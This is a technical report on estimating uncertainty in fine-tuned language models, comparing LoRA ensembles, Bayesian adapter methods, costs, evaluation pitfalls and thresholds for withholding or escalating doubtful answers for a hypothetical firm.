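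A new output layer worked best in the first three rows. A model that writes out its answers will normally keep the base's output layer, so the last two rows used random starting weights in the LoRA adapters instead. Changing the data order worked about as well in those two rows, and the paper concludes that any of the three methods creates enough variety. It suggests that the large number of possible tokens gives the members more ways to differ.

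The amount of training may also matter. The models that wrote answers were trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 for up to four passes through the data. Taparia and colleagues, whose adapters scored near chance on trivia, used a fifth of that rate and a single pass. Adapters that move further from the base could differ more from one another, but these two experiments don't establish whether this explains the gap.

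In this test, disagreement tracks average accuracy on a whole dataset, an easier task than finding individual wrong answers. Gleave and Irving also gave every member a new output layer, but disagreement between the members was still only a weak guide to which predictions were wrong.

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) reports a much stronger link between disagreement and error. Its system uses reinforcement learning to search for good solutions to problems such as designing molecules. The ensemble members share almost the whole model and differ only in small LoRA adapters on the final layer. To vary the data, the system draws a random whole number for each solution, separately for each member, and the solution counts that many times in the member's training. Each member ignores the roughly 37 per cent of solutions that draw a zero.

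The adapters begin with identical predictions, which diverge because the adapters train at a learning rate 10 to 100 times that of the shared part. The probability each member assigns to a solution implies a prediction of that solution's reward. Menet and colleagues found that the variance of these predictions correlated almost perfectly with their squared error on the molecule tasks.

This shows that members with a common base can disagree more where their error is higher, at least when they keep getting scores for their own outputs. The firm's members would get no such feedback on new questions. Disagreement and error can also both shrink as a search proceeds, which may explain some of the correlation. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that sharing most of the model may make their uncertainty estimates worse than a standard ensemble's.

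For the firm, resampling of this kind would mainly reveal answers that depend on very few records. Suppose only one letter gives the year the bridge opened. With five members, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one trains without that letter and relies on the base's guess. The members may then disagree, which is useful if the letter contains a misprint. But they may also disagree if the letter is right, so disagreement would measure how well the records support the answer, not whether the answer is correct.

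### Training members to differ

Developers can also reward disagreement directly during training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with their byte-level models by giving each copy a bonus for predictions that differed from the original's. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the copies' predictions got worse, which cancelled 93 to 106 per cent of the benefit. Most of the new disagreement came from new errors, so it did little to reveal existing errors.

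By contrast, in the smallest model tested, independently trained members disagreed about four times as much as ordinary late copies, with practically the same average loss. More disagreement is therefore a sign of a better ensemble only if the members remain as accurate as before.

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, take a less direct approach. They train several LoRA adapters together and let each one concentrate on the examples it already handles best. If p_m is the probability that member m gives to the correct output, the loss for M members is

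−(1/α) × log [ (1/M) × Σ p_m^α ]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the members' average loss, so every member has to learn every example. At α = 1, it is the loss of their averaged prediction, so one good member can make up for the others. In between, member m's share of the training signal is p_m^α divided by the sum of p_k^α over all members k. If two members give the correct output probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their shares are equal at α = 0 and about 75 and 25 per cent at α = 0.8.

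Suppose a generalist gives a probability of 0.3 to each of two training examples, while each of two specialists gives 0.9 to one example and 0.01 to the other. As α approaches 0, the method favors the generalist, because 0.3 × 0.3 is larger than 0.9 × 0.01. At α = 1 it favors the specialists, because 0.9 + 0.01 is larger than 0.3 + 0.3. The switch happens at an α of about 0.56.

For each of three base models, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained eight adapters in this way on exam questions. The adapters performed much alike with α = 0 but specialised with α = 0.8, and accuracy then improved mainly on questions that the base model had answered wrongly. This is encouraging because models fine-tuned from the same base would otherwise share those errors. But better accuracy on these questions does not show that disagreement would flag the remaining errors.

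In a second test, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues measured disagreement itself. They calculated how much refusal rates varied among ten adapters that had learned when to refuse requests, for each of three kinds of prompt. The table gives the variance at α = 0, then at α = 0.8.

| Base model | Ordinary prompts | Borderline prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 0.006 / 0.005 | 0.054 / 0.118 | 0.050 / 0.052 |
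| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.0003 / 0.0001 | 0.045 / 0.096 | 0.020 / 0.022 |
| Nemotron 3 8B | 0.00001 / 0.00001 | 0.060 / 0.141 | 0.047 / 0.046 |

Disagreement roughly doubled on the borderline prompts and hardly changed on the others, so the method did not just add noise everywhere. However, reasonable people may disagree about whether to refuse a borderline request, so the extra disagreement could reflect conflicting examples in the training data. That would be closer to data uncertainty than to missing knowledge.

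The same could happen with the bridge that opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1934. If one adapter learns 1932 and another learns 1934, they disagree although both answers are correct. In theory, an α below 1 discourages this when each adapter could instead give each year a probability of 0.5. At α = 0.8, the loss is 0.69 if both adapters do so and 0.87 if each is certain of a different year. At α = 1 the two losses are equal, so the objective doesn't discourage the adapters from learning different years.

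Specialisation also needs at least one member that fits an example better than the rest. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues note that the method does not automatically handle inputs that every adapter fits badly. They suggest that such inputs may need filtering, a refusal to answer, or help from additional models.

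## What does an ensemble cost, and do cheaper substitutes keep the signal?

The firm has to train and store the members of an ensemble once, then run them every time an employee asks a question. LoRA has made the training short and the storage small. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical training run took 5 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so five adapters would take less than two hours. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained five adapters of 3.4 million parameters each for Mistral 7B, an open model. At two bytes per parameter, the five adapters add 34 megabytes to the 14-gigabyte base model, while five models of that size from different developers would take up about 70 gigabytes.

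The cost of answering questions is harder to reduce, and most of the cheaper substitutes for an ensemble do little about it.

### Five members or five samples?

A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass. In each attention layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from that token. The program stores these lists so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. The model then generates its answer one token per pass. Each pass loads all the weights from memory, so generating a token is much slower than processing one from the prompt.

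Suppose the employee's question comes with 2,000 tokens of records and the answer is 20 tokens long:

| Method | Prompt tokens read | Answer tokens written one at a time | Answer tokens scored in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and its likelihood | 2,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Five samples from one model | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Five adapters, each writing an answer | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| One adapter writing, four scoring its answer | 10,000 | 20 | 80 |

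Five samples from one model can share the prompt's stored keys and values because the same weights produced them, but models with different adapters usually cannot. For example, the adapters that Taparia and colleagues trained change the matrices that compute values, so the stored values differ from the first layer onwards and every later layer receives different input. Each ensemble member therefore has to process the prompt separately. If the members run in parallel, each also needs memory for its own keys and values. For Mistral 7B, the keys and values of a 2,000-token prompt take up about 260 megabytes, nearly 40 times as much as one of Balabanov and Linander's adapters.

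This difference hardly matters with a 100-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. Repeated sampling and an ensemble of adapters both generate 5,000 tokens for five answers, and the adapters process only 400 more prompt tokens. Scoring a single answer saves far more computation, because one member generates the 1,000 tokens and each of the others needs only one pass over them.

Ensemble members can share more computation if they differ only near the end of the network, as Menet and colleagues' adapters do, but this can lower accuracy. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, quote earlier results on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in which five models with different last layers were 72 per cent accurate, compared with 86 per cent for five ordinary LoRA adapters.

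### Ways to get several predictions from one base

Turkoglu and colleagues reduce the number of parameters that each member needs. They factorise each weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V describe directions in the matrix's output and input, and the singular values in Σ set how strongly the matrix passes on each direction. All members keep the base model's U and V, but each has its own Σ. The members start with random differences of about 1 per cent in these values and then train together. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each member needs 4,096 numbers, compared with 65,536 for a LoRA adapter of rank 8. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that members can inherit the base model's biases because they only rescale its directions.

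Bayesian versions of LoRA train one adapter and a probability distribution around it. Each random draw from the distribution gives a slightly different adapter, which plays the part of an ensemble member. The methods differ in how they choose the distribution:

- Laplace approximation takes a finished adapter and measures how sharply the training loss rises when its weights change. It allows more variation in directions where the loss hardly rises.
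- BLoB learns an average and a spread for every entry of the adapter's matrix A during training.
- ScalaBL learns a distribution over only as many numbers as the adapter's rank.
- TFB adds noise to a finished adapter. It searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on a set of familiar examples within a chosen tolerance.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates both of the adapter's matrices from small random matrices, which adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds only 520 parameters. It treats an adapter of rank 8 as the sum of eight simpler pieces and randomly switches each piece on or off with its own learned probability.

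Dropout, which Fomicheva and colleagues used in place of an ensemble of translation models, is an older and simpler substitute, but it is unreliable on pretrained language models. Turkoglu and colleagues used it with BERT, a small older model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 84.9 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for a single model without dropout.

Adding noise to a model at run time requires no training. *TokUR* adds random low-rank noise to the attention weights and measures how much the noisy copies disagree about each token. The unperturbed model writes the answer, so the noise affects only the score. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds noise to the text's embeddings rather than the weights and measures how much each token's probability varies. One draw of noise covers the whole text, so a single pass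 scores every token.

All these methods except separate training and singular value ensembles vary one model around a central setting. Noise large enough to change a confident wrong answer may also change confident right ones, so these methods can expose confident errors only if wrong answers change more easily than right ones when the weights or wording vary.

### What the substitutes save

Lin and colleagues compared the costs of several methods when fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions about everyday situations. All figures are multiples of the cost of one ordinary LoRA adapter:

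| Method | Predictions per question | Training time | Peak memory | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| BLoB | 4 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Laplace approximation | not applicable | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 2 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.79 |

The memory figure for separate adapters is for training them at the same time, each with its own copy of the base. A firm that trains them one after another needs only the memory for one. Much of Bayesian-LoRA's apparent reduction in answering time comes from making fewer predictions. With four predictions, it takes 2.79 times as long as one adapter, close to the 3 times for three separate adapters. Per prediction, it takes about 30 per cent less time.

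The comparison with separately trained adapters also covers only the resources each method needs. Lin and colleagues' main tables of accuracy and calibration include the checkpoints from one training run but not the separate adapters, so they do not show whether Bayesian-LoRA loses any of the signal by using fewer resources.

Singular value ensembles need less storage than separate full copies of a model, but no less computation. In tests of eight-member BERT ensembles by Turkoglu and colleagues, full copies added 700 per cent to the model's parameters, LoRA adapters added 10.3 per cent and singular values added 1.0 per cent. All three needed the same number of arithmetic operations to answer. The LoRA and singular value ensembles each took 21.9 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for eight separate networks run in turn and 313 for the Laplace approximation.

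Zhang and colleagues' method took 46 to 72 per cent of ordinary LoRA's training time, but with ten predictions per question it took 4.4 to 7.8 times as long to evaluate. BLoB took about 10 times as long in their tests. Samplawski and colleagues also found that every method that averages several predictions was much slower than a single adapter, and that none was significantly faster than the others. For a firm that trains once and answers thousands of questions, the number of passes per question matters more than any savings in training time.

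### Better calibration is not proof of useful disagreement

Most tests of these methods ask whether the averaged prediction is well calibrated. These are averages of Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 85.1% | 0.121 |
| Adapter with dropout left on | 85.2% | 0.112 |
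| Separately trained adapters | 85.8% | 0.102 |
| Laplace approximation | 84.5% | 0.055 |
| TFB | 84.3% | 0.049 |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 0.047 |
| Random switching of adapter pieces | 85.1% | 0.041 |

By this measure, every substitute except dropout does better than a real ensemble. Averaging separate adapters barely reduces overconfidence, as one would expect if ensemble members that share a base model remain very similar.

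However, Zhang and colleagues' method kept more than half of its improvement over an ordinary adapter when they ran it in a single pass, replacing each random switch with its average setting. The calibration error was then 0.074 on average. A single pass has no disagreement to measure, so this part of the improvement must come from the different training.

Temperature scaling, a still simpler correction, often does as well. It divides a model's logits by one constant, chosen on held-out examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Samplawski and colleagues found it competitive with BLoB and TFB for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It compared less favourably in Lin and colleagues' results on the smaller WinoGrande training set, where it reduced the calibration error from 0.308 to 0.128, while Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 0.049. When a question has two options, temperature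 scaling never changes which answers rank as most doubtful, so it cannot help the firm decide which ones to check.

The usual tests may also be too easy. Samplawski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, so the experiment mostly measures what the base model already knew. On a task about logic circuits, accuracy rose from 38.7 to 84.2 per cent, so an uncertainty method has more to detect. They also varied the amount of training data for WinoGrande. The Bayesian methods helped when there were few examples, but all the methods performed more alike as the number grew. The firm's records concern one bridge, so its dataset may be small enough for these methods to help.

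A few experiments use disagreement itself as the signal. Turkoglu and colleagues trained image classifiers on 100 kinds of object, then used mutual information to measure how much ensemble members disagreed on familiar photographs and on unfamiliar ones from another collection. Mutual information was 3.4 times as high on the unfamiliar photographs for a singular value ensemble, and 3.2 times as high for separately trained networks. The singular value members disagreed much less overall, but their disagreement was concentrated on the unfamiliar photographs. They were also about as good as the separate networks at identifying misclassified photographs. This is encouraging evidence that a restricted ensemble can keep the signal, although it comes from image classifiers rather than language models.

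Samplawski and colleagues used uncertainty to choose training examples for a model that matches plots to equations. Each method started with ten labelled plots and repeatedly added the ten others it was most uncertain about, measured by mutual information, or by entropy for single-model methods. The methods that average several predictions, except Laplace, then gave the correct equation a higher probability than the single-model methods did. ScalaBL did especially well, and separately trained adapters also did well. But these methods also averaged their predictions in the final test, so their better results may not come from choosing better examples.

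### How disagreement changes during fine-tuning

Balabanov and Linander tracked entropy and mutual information while training their five Mistral adapters for ten passes through the data. They used three sets of questions with single-letter answers: CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday life (9,741 training questions), and MMLU exam questions in social sciences (397) and in science and mathematics (430).

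After the first few passes through the training data, the members' loss on new questions rose while their accuracy hardly fell, because they were becoming more confident in their wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, averaging the five members reduced this rise considerably, because they were confident in different answers. On the MMLU questions, five members did no better than one. Balabanov and Linander suggest that the training sets were so small that the adapters overfitted before learning much that was general.

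The adapters trained on CommonsenseQA were then tested on questions from the MMLU groups. After three training passes, when loss on CommonsenseQA was lowest, many wrong answers in science and mathematics had high entropy but low mutual information. The members made similarly uncertain predictions, so total uncertainty would have caught these errors but disagreement alone would have missed them. After six passes, mutual information had risen more for wrong answers than for right ones. On the social science questions, entropy fell with further training, and the ensemble became confident in some wrong answers.

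Longer training can therefore make disagreement more informative while making each member less trustworthy. This is relevant to Taparia and colleagues' near-chance result, because their adapters trained for only one pass. Balabanov and Linander's ensemble members diverged even though their learning rate was a quarter of the one Taparia and colleagues used, so adapters can diverge at a low rate if they train for long enough.

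Their results also show that the adapters trained on science and mathematics had higher uncertainty on new questions from those subjects than on social science or everyday questions. A detector for unfamiliar inputs based on this ensemble would therefore have flagged questions more often in the subjects it was trained on.

### What is known about longer answers

*TokUR* observed in 2025 that researchers had tested Bayesian fine-tuning mainly on classification and multiple-choice questions. The later papers have filled only part of the gap:

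| Work | Answers in its language tests | Reports how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Balabanov and Linander | One letter | No |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | One letter or label | No, only for images |
| Samplawski and colleagues | One choice or label | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Mostly one choice, also running text and worked maths | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly one choice, also short free answers | Yes |
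| Taparia and colleagues | Short free answers and worked maths | Yes |
| *TokUR* | Worked maths | Yes |

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on competition mathematics and measured the calibration of its written solutions. Calibration error was 0.122 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.107 with temperature scaling, 0.084 with BLoB and 0.058 with Bayesian-LoRA. Accuracy was 49.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 51.1 per cent with Bayesian-LoRA. The better calibration thus extends to long text, but good calibration averaged over thousands of routine tokens does not show that the method can identify solutions with wrong answers.

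In a test closer to the firm's problem, Zhang and colleagues had several random versions of one adapter answer trivia questions in free text, and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence score. Their own method had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.819 for BLoB and 0.807 for TFB. Taparia and colleagues' five separate adapters had scored 0.499 on questions from the same collection. Both studies used versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

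This is the best evidence that a cheap substitute can give a useful signal on generated answers, but the reason for the difference is uncertain. Random versions of an adapter may vary more than adapters trained briefly at a low learning rate. If the answers also involved random decoding, part of the score would come from ordinary sampling variation, which alone gave Taparia and colleagues an AUROC of 0.731. Zhang and colleagues did not include repeated samples from one fixed adapter in their comparison, which would have separated the two explanations.

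*TokUR* reports that summing the mutual information over all tokens in a long answer identified wrong maths solutions better than its baselines did on three sets of problems. This shows that noise added at run time can produce a working score for long text, but some of the score's success may come from length, since the sum grows with every token.

These papers include no comparable test of singular value ensembles, so the firm can only reason from how the method works. Each member has fixed weights and can write or score a long answer like any other model. With a Bayesian method, the program must either keep one random draw of the weights for the whole answer or make a new draw at every token, a choice that doesn't arise in single-letter tests. A draw kept for the whole answer behaves like an ensemble member, with consistent predictions throughout. If the program makes a new draw at every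 token, as *TokUR* assumes in its calculations, it averages the members token by token and loses the link between one part of an answer and the next. It would also have to recompute the stored keys and values at each step to keep them consistent with the weights.

Scoring a finished answer avoids most of this computation. The firm can write the answer once with the average adapter, then make one pass over the text for each of several random draws. This takes about as much compute as the scoring row in the first table, and the firm has to train only one adapter. The single-token results don't show whether the resulting disagreement is as good a sign of errors in inspection reports as it is of wrong letters.

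## How should a signal be tested and turned into a rule for withholding answers?

To find out which signal works on its own records, the firm has to test each signal on questions it already knows the answers to. It marks each model's answers right or wrong and checks whether the wrong ones got higher uncertainty scores. Either step can unfairly favour one signal.

### How marking changes the ranking

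When answers are free text, a program has to decide whether each one matches the reference answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared 14 uncertainty scores on question-answering datasets under different marking methods. Their reference was an average over several language models acting as judges. They then chose the marking method that most favoured each score. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a score ranked among the best three:

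| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Likelihood of the greedy output (G-NLL) | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |

A researcher who chose the marking method after seeing the results could make several signals, even answer length, look like leading methods.

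Random marking errors do less harm. If each mark has probability p of being wrong, regardless of the answer, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p at 0.1, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.74 and 0.66, so their order stays the same. The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. If only a fifth of the answers are wrong, the same noise lowers 0.80 to 0.70.

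Marking errors that depend on the answer can change how signals rank. Word-overlap tests often mark long correct answers wrong, and long answers also have low sequence likelihoods, so likelihood appears to detect errors in answers that are actually correct. Santilli and colleagues found that scores based only on length were competitive under word-overlap marking but came last when language models marked the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language models' marks agreed best with theirs.

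Judges also add noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04 with one judge, and that using four judges roughly halved it. They recommend using judges with different models and prompts, calculating the AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. Using more than about ten judgements brought little further benefit.

They also recommend tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code with tests to pass. The firm could do the same with questions that ask for a year or a total. They also check whether uncertainty rises on unanswerable questions and on passages with shuffled words. They summarise many experiments with Elo ratings, a system from chess, by treating each experiment as a game between two scores. No score was best at every kind of task.

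Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as judge and as part of the signal can inflate the signal's results, so an ensemble should not include the judge.

### Comparisons that favour one signal

Combining easy and hard questions can make a useless score look good. Suppose the firm tests 1,000 questions about dates, with 100 wrong answers, and 1,000 about costs, with 500 wrong answers. A score that is 0 for every date question and 1 for every cost question has an AUROC of 0.5 within each group, but 0.74 over all 2,000 questions. The firm should report each group separately. Hamidieh and colleagues analyzed their tasks both separately and pooled, and adding disagreement to sampling gave an average advantage in both analyses.

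The signals should also be compared using the same amount of computation. Ten samples from each of five models make 50 answers, so comparing them with ten samples from one model would favour the ensemble. Even the same number of answers can require different amounts of computation. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out that checking a 7-billion-parameter model against one with 70 billion adds ten times the original computation.

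An ensemble may also do better because its answers are more accurate, even if its signal is no better at detecting errors. Suppose one model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the ensemble's majority vote gets 850. If each system withholds 100 answers, 70 of them wrong, the single model's error rate falls to 14.4 per cent and the ensemble's to 8.9 per cent. Both systems withheld the same number of wrong answers, so the difference comes from the vote. A fair test applies every signal to the same answers and reports any gain from voting separately.

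### Lessons from passing questions to a larger model

A firm can pass a question to a stronger model instead of withholding a doubtful answer. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether repeated sampling shows when this is worthwhile. They drew ten answers from Gemma 3 1B, calculated semantic entropy by counting, and used Gemma 3 12B as the stronger model. They warn of five errors, including some they had made themselves.

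One mistake in testing a signal is failing to specify what it should predict. On 250 school maths problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting whether the small model was wrong, but only 0.734 for predicting whether the large model would correct it. Both models failed on 43 per cent of the problems. The small model's answers may vary on such a problem, but passing it to the large model doesn't produce a correct answer.

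Leaving out a difficulty baseline can be just as misleading. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both visible in the question, gave 0.839 and 0.830, so the ten samples and many comparisons used for semantic entropy added nothing useful. On the school maths problems, though, semantic entropy clearly beat a difficulty score based on the number of steps in the reference solution (0.871 against 0.649).

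Researchers can also choose a test on which even a perfect rule would gain little. A perfect rule for deciding which questions to pass to the large model would have beaten always using that model by only 2.1 percentage points on the artificial problems, compared with 8.8 on the school problems. Researchers can calculate this limit from the two models' marked answers before computing any uncertainty score.

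The fourth error is to ignore the cost of sampling. If an answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model, the average cost per question is

k + r × γ

where k is the number of samples and r is the share of questions passed on. With k at 10, r at 0.56 and γ at 12, the cost is 16.7, while always using the large model costs 12. The rule was more accurate, at 52.8 per cent compared with 48.4, but also 39 per cent more expensive. In a later run, five samples cost 11.6 and gave 52.0 per cent accuracy, so the expense came largely from an unnecessarily high k.

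In that run, taking more samples also changed the answers, not just the score. The system reported the small model's most common answer, and its accuracy before passing on any questions rose from 31.2 per cent with three samples to 39.2 per cent with ten.

The last error is to generalise from one dataset. Length-normalised likelihood had an AUROC of about 0.43 for finding the small model's errors on the artificial problems and 0.65 on the school problems. A method that needs less computation used the results of similar past questions to predict whether the large model would succeed. Its AUROC fell from 0.908 on the artificial problems to 0.518 on the school problems.

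The positive result for semantic entropy comes from one dataset and one pair of models. Two runs on the same artificial problems differed by 0.037, so Pishehvar and colleagues treat gaps below about 0.04 as noise. Their controls would work equally well for ensemble disagreement, which may also rise just because a question looks hard.

### From a score to a threshold

Suppose the firm checks 1,000 answers and finds 200 wrong. It ranks all 1,000 by uncertainty and withholds the 100 most uncertain, of which 70 are wrong and 30 are right. That leaves 130 errors in 900 released answers, an error rate of 14.4 per cent. Withholding 100 answers at random would leave the rate at about 20 per cent, and withholding 100 wrong answers would lower it to 11.1 per cent.

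Whether to withhold more answers depends on the cost of checking them and the cost of releasing wrong ones. If checking an answer costs £5 and releasing a wrong one costs £25, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20 per cent. Checking the first 100 answers, which contain 70 errors, costs £500 and prevents £1,750 of losses. If the next 100 contain only 15 errors, checking them also costs £500 but prevents only £375 of losses.

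The firm should compare signals at the share of answers it plans to withhold. When Hamidieh and colleagues withheld only the most uncertain tenth of answers, their combined score was more accurate than sampling on four tasks, less accurate on four and equally accurate on two, despite its better average AUROC on all ten. These differences are small and noisy, but they show that a better AUROC may not improve a particular withholding rule.

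To apply the rule to new questions, the firm needs a fixed threshold. If the 100th highest score among the marked answers is 0.62, it withholds every new answer that scores 0.62 or more. The marked questions must be held out from fine-tuning. A model tends to be more confident on examples it has trained on, so a threshold set on those would be too low and would withhold too many new answers.

The number of marked answers limits how low an error rate the firm can promise. A measured error rate of 14.4 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 17 per cent with 900 released answers, but about 7 to 22 per cent with 90. If the firm tries several signals and thresholds and keeps the best, the measured rate will also tend to be too low, so the firm needs a separate set of marked questions for the final test.

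Default thresholds are a poor substitute for thresholds chosen by testing. Pishehvar and colleagues' method based on past questions made the right decision for 73 per cent of school maths problems at the default threshold of 0.5, whereas never passing on a question would have been right for 80 per cent.

### When the inputs change

A threshold can fail when wrong answers become more common, even if the signal works as well as before. In the example, the rule withholds 35 per cent of wrong answers and 3.75 per cent of right ones. Suppose the firm takes on a second bridge with poorer records, and 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If those two percentages stay the same, the rule withholds 140 wrong answers and about 22 right ones. Then 31 per cent of the released answers are wrong, more than twice the rate the firm measured.

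The scores can also shift. A sequence-likelihood threshold set on short answers will withhold too many long ones. If a model copies unfamiliar text with high confidence, its answers can pass the threshold every time.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds carry over. They set thresholds on 500 questions to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then applied them to 1,000 trivia questions. The table shows the average gap between the chosen share and the share actually caught, over all possible targets, for Llama 3 8B:

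| Score | Set on trivia | Set on Google questions | Set on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Network count of meanings | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |

All four thresholds worked well on the kind of question used to set them. When the threshold was set on maths, the share of errors caught by the network score was off by an average of 19 percentage points. The effect varied by model. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap for semantic entropy was no larger with a threshold set on maths than with one set on trivia. None of the 19 methods tested was an ensemble of models, so the results do not show how well a threshold on disagreement works on other kinds of question.

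Evidence from image classifiers somewhat favours ensembles. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found that temperature scaling gave good calibration on images like those used to set the temperature, but calibration worsened sharply as the images changed. Ensembles stayed better calibrated under large changes, and five members gave most of the benefit. These results are about calibration and don't show how well a threshold on disagreement would work.

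Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors in the prompt had little effect on most scores, but telling the model to answer confidently made many of them less reliable. The firm should therefore test the threshold again if it changes its standard instructions. It should also regularly check a random sample of released answers, since checking only the withheld ones would not show how many errors get through.

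### Combining signals

The simplest way to combine several scores is to average them, which Bakman and colleagues found could improve results noticeably. The scores need a common scale first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the average.

Adding a weak score can make the combined signal worse, though. On the artificial arithmetic problems, adding the below-chance likelihood score to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.752. The firm should check each score separately on held-out questions before combining them.

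CoCoA, short for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches, multiplies two signals instead. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, define the uncertainty of an output y as

U(y) = u(y) × (1/M) × Σ [1 − s(y, y_i)]

Here u(y) is a likelihood-based uncertainty such as −log P(y | x), the y_i are M sampled answers, and s is the similarity of each to y on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk, which treats the model's samples as possible right answers and chooses the output with the lowest expected loss. The loss is u(y) multiplied by the dissimilarity between y and a sampled answer.

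In the earlier example of one answer in several wordings, likelihood ranked "1908" (0.6) as safer than "1932" (0.4). If nine of ten samples give 1932, the CoCoA score for "1932" is 0.92 × 0.1, or 0.09. If four of ten samples contradict "1908", its score is 0.51 × 0.4, or 0.20. CoCoA therefore correctly ranks "1932" as safer.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on question answering, translation and summarisation. These are the average prediction rejection ratios for a Llama model, calculated for withholding up to half the answers:

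| Task | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | CoCoA with sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.451 |
| Translation | 0.399 | 0.343 | 0.519 |
| Summarisation | 0.328 | 0.033 | 0.378 |

CoCoA also improved on sequence likelihood for all three tasks with Mistral and Falcon models. Multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them.

But if every sample has the same meaning as the output, the product is 0 whatever the likelihood, so a confident error still gets the lowest possible score.

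*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may require too much computation when users need fast answers. A version called CoCoA Light trains a small model to predict the dissimilarity from the language model's internal representation of its answer. Training uses sampled answers but doesn't require anyone to mark them as right or wrong. After training, the language model generates only one answer to each new question. Vashurin and colleagues report almost no loss of performance.

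Xue and colleagues combine sampling with a second model's answers:

(1 − λ) × dissimilarity within the first model + λ × dissimilarity between the two models

When λ is 1, this is the same kind of score as Hamidieh and colleagues' combined score, with one other model. With a well-chosen λ, the average performed nearly as well as a neural network trained on the same comparisons to predict errors.

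### When to consult other models

To save computation, Xue and colleagues propose consulting a second model only when the first model's samples vary moderately. Their rule accepts an answer if the first model's samples vary little and rejects it if they vary a lot. When the second model is consulted, the rule rejects the answer if the two models' samples differ too much. The thresholds are set using questions whose answers have been marked right or wrong.

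The tests covered 20 pairs of models and three sets of questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC from consulting it was 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Keeping 95 per cent of that gain required consulting it on 72 to 87 per cent of questions, so the questions where it helped were evidently not confined to a narrow middle range of scores.

Hamidieh and colleagues object to accepting consistent answers unchecked, because in their tests disagreement separated right from wrong answers best when the first model's samples agreed. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose the firm's 1,000 answers divide like this:

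| Ten samples from the firm's model | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 600 | 60 |
| Vary moderately | 300 | 70 |
| Vary widely | 100 | 70 |

The firm withholds the last group and can ask another model about the others. Suppose the other model contradicts 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones when the samples agree, and 60 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones when they vary moderately. The firm also withholds any answer the other model contradicts.

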